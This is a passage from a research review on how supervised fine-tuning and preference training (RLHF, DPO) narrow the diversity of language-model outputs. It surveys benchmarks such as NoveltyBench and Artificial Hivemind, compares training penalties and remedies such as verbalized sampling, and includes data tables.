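In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with RLHF at β = 0.05. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike in phrasing and much closer in embedding distance. A third measure, based on how often the summaries contradict each other, showed no meaningful difference, which is unsurprising because good summaries of one post ought to agree. GPT-4, the judge, also rated the RLHF summaries higher.

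A model can also write in much the same way whatever the prompt. To test for this, Kirk and colleagues took one summary from each post and measured variety across posts. RLHF reduced this variety on some measures, but far less than it reduced variety within a prompt. They also sampled 16 summaries from the fine-tuned model and kept the one the reward model scored highest. This didn't reduce phrase or embedding variety across posts, so the reward model's scoring can't by itself explain the drop.

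They then raised β, expecting performance to fall and variety to rise. Performance did fall, but so did variety among responses to the same prompt. The KL formula can't explain this, since at a very large β its optimum is the fine-tuned model, which was more varied. As with the theorem-proving runs, the optimum seems to be a poor guide to what a particular training run does.

The same measures showed no meaningful differences between models that followed general instructions. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the measures work badly on long responses.

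### Ten answers to the same request

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts distinct answers, treating two as different if a user who has seen one would probably still benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names count as the same answer. The researchers labeled 1,100 pairs by this rule and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. The classifier agreed with their labels on 79% of the other 100, although an appendix gives 71%, so individual counts are rough.

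The benchmark has 1,100 prompts, of which 1,000 come from real conversations with ChatGPT. Each of 20 models answered every prompt ten times at a temperature of 1. A second score, utility, combines variety with quality:

utility = (1 − p)/(1 − p^k) · Σ p^(i−1) q_i

Here k is the number of answers, and q_i is the quality of the i-th answer on a scale of 1 to 10, or zero if it repeats an earlier one. The formula describes a user who asks for another answer with probability p, which the benchmark sets at 0.8.

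| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

The smallest Llama model gave the most varied answers of all 20 models, but many of its answers were poor, so its utility was below GPT-4o's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's utility was barely above 2.24, which is what a model would score by repeating one perfect answer ten times.

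Larger models in a family usually gave fewer distinct answers. But all 20 models had gone through post-training, so the benchmark measures how varied their answers are now, not how much variety preference training removed.

Eight of the researchers also answered the 100 prompts they had written. Their answers were more varied than eight samples from any of the three models in that comparison. Asked for the best car of 2023, they named eight different cars, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five printed samples. But this compares each model with eight people, any one of whom would probably name the same car every time. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues acknowledge that users may want a model to be equally consistent on such questions. A request to roll a 20-sided die, however, should produce varied results, and GPT-4o's printed rolls all fell between 13 and 17 (14, 17, 15,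 17 and 13).

### Sameness between models

If every model had its own favorite joke, a person who used only one model would keep hearing the same joke, but users of different models would hear different ones. If all the models share a favorite, people will keep hearing the same joke even when they switch models.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar responses were within a single model and between models. They tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests from real users, with 50 responses per request, and reported 25 of the models in detail. Within a single model, the average similarity between responses to a request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform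 Yourself."

For comparison, Jiang and colleagues note that responses to unrelated requests have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues object that any two sensible answers to the same request will be far more alike. They took responses from 43 of the original models and compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was between 0.70 and 0.72.

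An average similarity of 0.71 between models is what one would expect if their ideas were different, which undermines much of the case for sameness between models. The evidence for sameness within a model is stronger. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61% of pairs from the same model exceeded 0.8 under a sampling method meant to increase variety, compared with 20% to 32% of the different-idea pairs. Schaeffer and colleagues found similar results in 15 newer models, where the average similarity within each model was 0.805.

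Counting ideas gives better evidence of how similar different models' responses are. Jiang and colleagues described the metaphors for time as two clusters, rivers and weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 of the original study's responses, 90% used a river and 3% used weaving. Each of the 43 models contributed 50 responses, or 2.3% of the total, so at most four models could have avoided rivers altogether.

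Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics, though, and rivers are a very old human metaphor for it. Without a matched set of human answers, we can't tell whether the models' answers are less varied than people's or just repeat what people usually write. Such a set is now hard to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants and suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions.

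### How much each stage removes

To attribute a loss of variety to preference training, researchers have to compare the same model before and after it. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) made this comparison using the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, whose developers released a checkpoint after each training stage. They had the model continue a poem and measured the embedding diversity of its outputs.

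| Stage | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Base model | 45.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 20.8% |
| After DPO | 10.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed 54% of the base model's diversity. Preference training with DPO then removed 48% of what was left, which was a large loss but smaller than the one from supervised fine-tuning.

Some of the base model's diversity may have been worthless. Using the same embedding model, Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between answers with different ideas, which corresponds to a diversity of 28% to 30%. The base model's 45% is well above that, perhaps because some of its continuations wandered off topic or made no sense. By the same comparison, the 10.8% after DPO is very low. The prompts were different, so these comparisons are only rough.

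*Narrative Flattening* (2026) compares fiction from one model family at the base model, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and verifier training stages, and reports that theme, emotion and style become less varied. O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, found that supervised and reward-based training have different effects on the variety of next-token predictions and of whole responses. The loss of variety at one stage on one measure therefore doesn't predict the loss on another measure.

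### Changing the penalty

Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on a dataset of human preferences using DPO with each of six penalties. They sampled 25 responses to each test prompt. Their α-divergences go from reverse KL at α = 0 to forward KL at α = 1, the opposite direction from the power divergences described earlier.

| Penalty | Accuracy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
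| Reverse KL | 67.2% | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.8% | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.8% | 0.849 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.4% | 0.839 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 0.834 | 0.210 |

Forward KL gives 39% more distinct word pairs than reverse KL, but the two are not equal in quality. Accuracy here is presumably the share of test comparisons in which the trained model favors the response that people preferred, so guessing would score 50%. All six accuracies are multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test of 256 comparisons and a standard error of about 3 points. If so, forward KL is not clearly better than guessing. A model that has hardly learned the preferences would probably keep most of its original variety, whatever the training penalty.

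By the same calculation, reverse KL and Jensen-Shannon differ by one comparison. Jensen-Shannon may give slightly more variety without losing accuracy, but the difference in distinct-2 is also small. A fairer test would lower β for forward KL until its accuracy matched that of reverse KL, then compare variety. In the earlier four-response example, matching the average score removed most of the difference between penalties unless optimization was strong.

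There is little later evidence. In GX-Chen and colleagues' test on creative questions, the forward KL version of their method produced more kinds of answers than the reverse KL version and scored higher on quality. The greater variety is consistent with Wang and colleagues' result, but here it came without a loss of quality. The difference in variety could be due to chance.

Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2024), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, give the entropy part of the reverse KL penalty its own weight, α. Their method, H-DPO, has the same objective as Slocum and colleagues' soft preference learning, with the coefficients written differently. H-DPO rewards variety more than DPO does when α is above 1, and less when α is below 1.

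In tests on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, raising α increased variety as intended: distinct-2 was 0.574 at α = 0.8, 0.633 under ordinary DPO and 0.690 at α = 1.2. Omura and colleagues were mainly interested in less variety, though, and their comparison of average benchmark scores covers only α from 0.8 to 1, so it can't show how the extra variety at α = 1.2 affects scores. Within that range, values slightly below 1 did a little better than DPO. On programming problems, for example, accuracy rose from 28.8% to 30.7% at α = 0.95. Slocum and colleagues did raise the entropy weight and also got more variety, but the text got worse at high settings.

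### Choosing unusual winners

Another approach keeps the penalty the same and changes the comparisons. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) sample several responses to each prompt and score them with a reward model. The winner is the most unusual response above a score threshold, and the loser is the least unusual response below one. A response counts as unusual if it differs a lot from the model's other responses. They then train the model on these pairs with ordinary DPO.

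Suppose a model writes ten jokes, and the threshold is 7.

| Joke | Copies | Score | Ordinary selection | Diverse selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common pun | 6 | 9 | Winner | |
| Odd but funny | 1 | 8 | | Winner |
| Common and flat | 2 | 3 | | Loser |
| Odd and flat | 1 | 2 | Loser | |

Pairing the highest-scoring joke with the lowest-scoring one would teach the model to write its most common pun more often and odd jokes less often. The diverse selection makes the odd, funny joke more likely without using the common pun as a loser. But it can help only with jokes that appear in the sample, and it would probably pick a bad joke as a winner if the reward model overrated it. GX-Chen and colleagues' bonus for rare, high-scoring answers has the same weakness.

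Chung and colleagues (2025) give a preference pair more weight when its winner is unusual. If all the comparisons agree, this mainly changes the speed of training, because the DPO loss for a pair keeps falling as the gap between winner and loser grows, whatever the pair's weight. The weights can change the outcome when raters disagree. Suppose an unusual story beats a conventional one in 40 of 100 comparisons. Doubling the weight of those 40 raises its weighted share of wins from 40% to 57%. With an even reference model and β = 0.1, the KL optimum then gives the unusual story a probability of 95%, compared with 1.7% without the weights. Weighting can therefore replace one narrow preference with another when β is small, so it needs careful tuning or a larger β.

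*CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) fine-tunes a model to insert a special marker that opens a passage of freer writing, similar to a base model's, and uses neither pruning nor reweighting. In a human evaluation, annotators rated the model's stories more creative than those of ordinary post-trained models in 70.3% of cases. On automatic measures, it matched or exceeded the diversity of systems that combine several models, without a loss of quality. Reinforcement learning on mathematics also produced scores about 4 to 5 points higher on two benchmarks when it started from this model rather than the ordinary one. Variety in writing may therefore help a model explore when it learns to solve problems.

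### Whether raters prefer typical text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues trace part of the loss to the raters. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters have this *typicality bias*, a conventional story will beat an equally good unusual one, and the reward model will learn to agree. The researchers model the score as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

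where r_true is the response's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the KL formula gives an optimum proportional to

π_ref(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally good responses, ordinary KL regularization keeps the reference model's proportions. Any positive α makes the exponent γ greater than 1, which shifts probability from rare responses to common ones, as sampling at a low temperature does.

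The researchers tested for the bias using 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate correctness and helpfulness separately. Both responses in each pair had the same correctness rating. People tended to rate the more typical response as more helpful, and the estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which base model was used to measure typicality.

If α is 0.57 and β is 0.1, then γ is 6.7, and two equally good stories that start at 80% and 20%, or odds of 4 to 1, would end up at about 10,800 to 1. But the estimate of α comes from the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For stories of 100 tokens, odds of 4 to 1 are a difference of only 0.014 per token, and a bias of 0.57 on that scale would raise the odds to 4.3 to 1. The effect is larger for stories that differ more in style. With a difference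 of 0.3 per token, the bias would multiply the more typical story's odds by 5.5.

Equally correct texts can also differ in quality. The data show that raters favor typical text, but some of that preference may be deserved, since typical text may be clearer or better organized and therefore more helpful. A stronger test would use stories or jokes that experts had matched for quality.

The theory offers an explanation for why different models write alike. If preference training pushes each model towards the most typical text, and the models learned what is typical from similar text, their outputs will converge. Jiang and colleagues also mention shared training data and training on other models' outputs as possible causes, but say the exact causes remain unclear.

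### Asking for several responses at once

Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose a remedy that requires no training, which they call *verbalized sampling*. A user who wants a joke asks the model for five jokes with a probability for each, and can add that every probability should be below 10%. They argue that the most typical response to a request for one joke is the most typical joke, but to a request for a distribution it is something like the distribution the model learned in pretraining. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states in this way, its stated probabilities closely matched how often the states appear in a large collection of web text.

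On poems, stories and jokes, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the embedding diversity of a direct request. People also rated pairs of responses from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Request | Jokes | Stories | Poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response at a time | 1.83 | 2.74 | 1.90 |
| A list of five | 2.93 | 2.76 | 2.07 |
| Five with probabilities | 3.01 | 3.06 | 2.39 |

For jokes, nearly all the improvement came from asking for a list, probably because a model that can see its earlier jokes avoids repeating them. The probabilities made more difference for poems and stories. A language model judged the poems to be similar in quality across methods, although the basic version of the method lowered quality somewhat, mainly in smaller models.

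*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) finds no consistent benefit from asking for probabilities on simple questions with many correct answers. In lists of up to 50 answers, GPT-4o covered 90% of the correct answers when simply asked for all of them, and 84% when also asked for probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 89% and 90%. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had found better coverage with probabilities on similar questions, so the result may depend on the exact prompt.

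Zhang, Diddee and colleagues also found that models gave the most varied answers when their previous answers stayed in the conversation. When the researchers repeatedly asked for a different answer this way, all three models roughly matched the variety of the eight human writers. A general instruction to give unique answers helped only slightly.

### Deleted or suppressed

With verbalized sampling, the Tulu 3 model's diversity stayed at about 30% through every stage of post-training. After DPO, this was nearly three times its diversity with a direct request. The weights were the same in both cases, so training can't have deleted everything that the direct request no longer produced.

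The example stories were also more varied with verbalized sampling. When the researchers directly asked for a story beginning "Without a goodbye," all three printed examples opened with a woman named Elara vanishing and her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, one story was about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, another about the last star going out, and a third about a DJ collapsing mid-song.

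This is good evidence that the model can still write unusual stories, but weaker evidence that it can still write any particular story from before training. A request for five stories is a different prompt, so it gives each story a different probability. The story about the last star could be fairly likely after that prompt and still have a probability of 10⁻²⁰ after the ordinary one, in which case someone who only uses the ordinary prompt would effectively never see it. The new stories may also not be the ones that training suppressed, since the comparison looks at how varied the stories are, not whether they are the same stories. Researchers could check this by taking good stories from the base model and computing their probabilities in the trained model under both prompts.

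Other attempts to recover variety have had mixed success. *SimpleStrat* reports that one model chose rock in 99 of 100 games of rock, paper, scissors. Its remedy is to divide the possible answers into groups and sample from each, which improved coverage by up to five times on questions with several answers. *Inducing Sustained Creativity LLM* argues that models still hold much unconventional knowledge that standard decoding hides, and gives examples from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. By contrast, *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* finds that changing the sampling and prompts was not enough to restore variety in book reviews and code.

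A model's failure to produce something on request would be a stronger sign of deletion. *Generative AI mode collapse* mentions models that refuse to write poetry without rhymes. Even that could be a strong habit rather than a lost ability. Fine-tuning on a few unrhymed poems would help distinguish the two. If the model learned much faster than one that had never seen such poems, it probably still had the ability.

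### Whether the lost variety was worth keeping

Some of the lost variety clearly wasn't worth keeping. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* notes that narrowing can improve code, because models more often write efficient programs. Lake and colleagues found that much of what a chat model had dropped from its answers was unhelpful.

A narrower model can offer more usable variety. Suppose a base model writes 16 stories, all different, but only four are readable. A trained model writes 16 readable stories of five kinds. The total number of kinds has fallen from 16 to five, but the number of readable kinds has risen from four to five. This advantage may disappear with more samples. In 1,600 samples, the base model would write about 400 readable stories, perhaps of many kinds, while the trained model might still be repeating its five. Pass@k results in mathematics show the same pattern,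 with trained models outperforming their starting models when given few attempts but falling behind when given many.

The objection is therefore strongest when a person wants one good story, and weaker when millions of people each ask for a story or when a writer looks through hundreds of ideas.

The removal of poor writing also can't account for the whole loss. If everything that training removed had been poor, restoring variety would always lower quality, but verbalized sampling and CreativeInstruct both increased variety with little or no measured loss of quality. Most of those quality scores come from language models, however, which may share the preferences that narrowed the writing. Jiang and colleagues collected ratings from 25 people for each of their examples and found that scores from reward models and language-model judges matched the human ratings less well on responses that people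 disagreed about, even when the responses were of similar overall quality. Such scores are therefore least reliable for responses like an unusual story that some readers love and others dislike.
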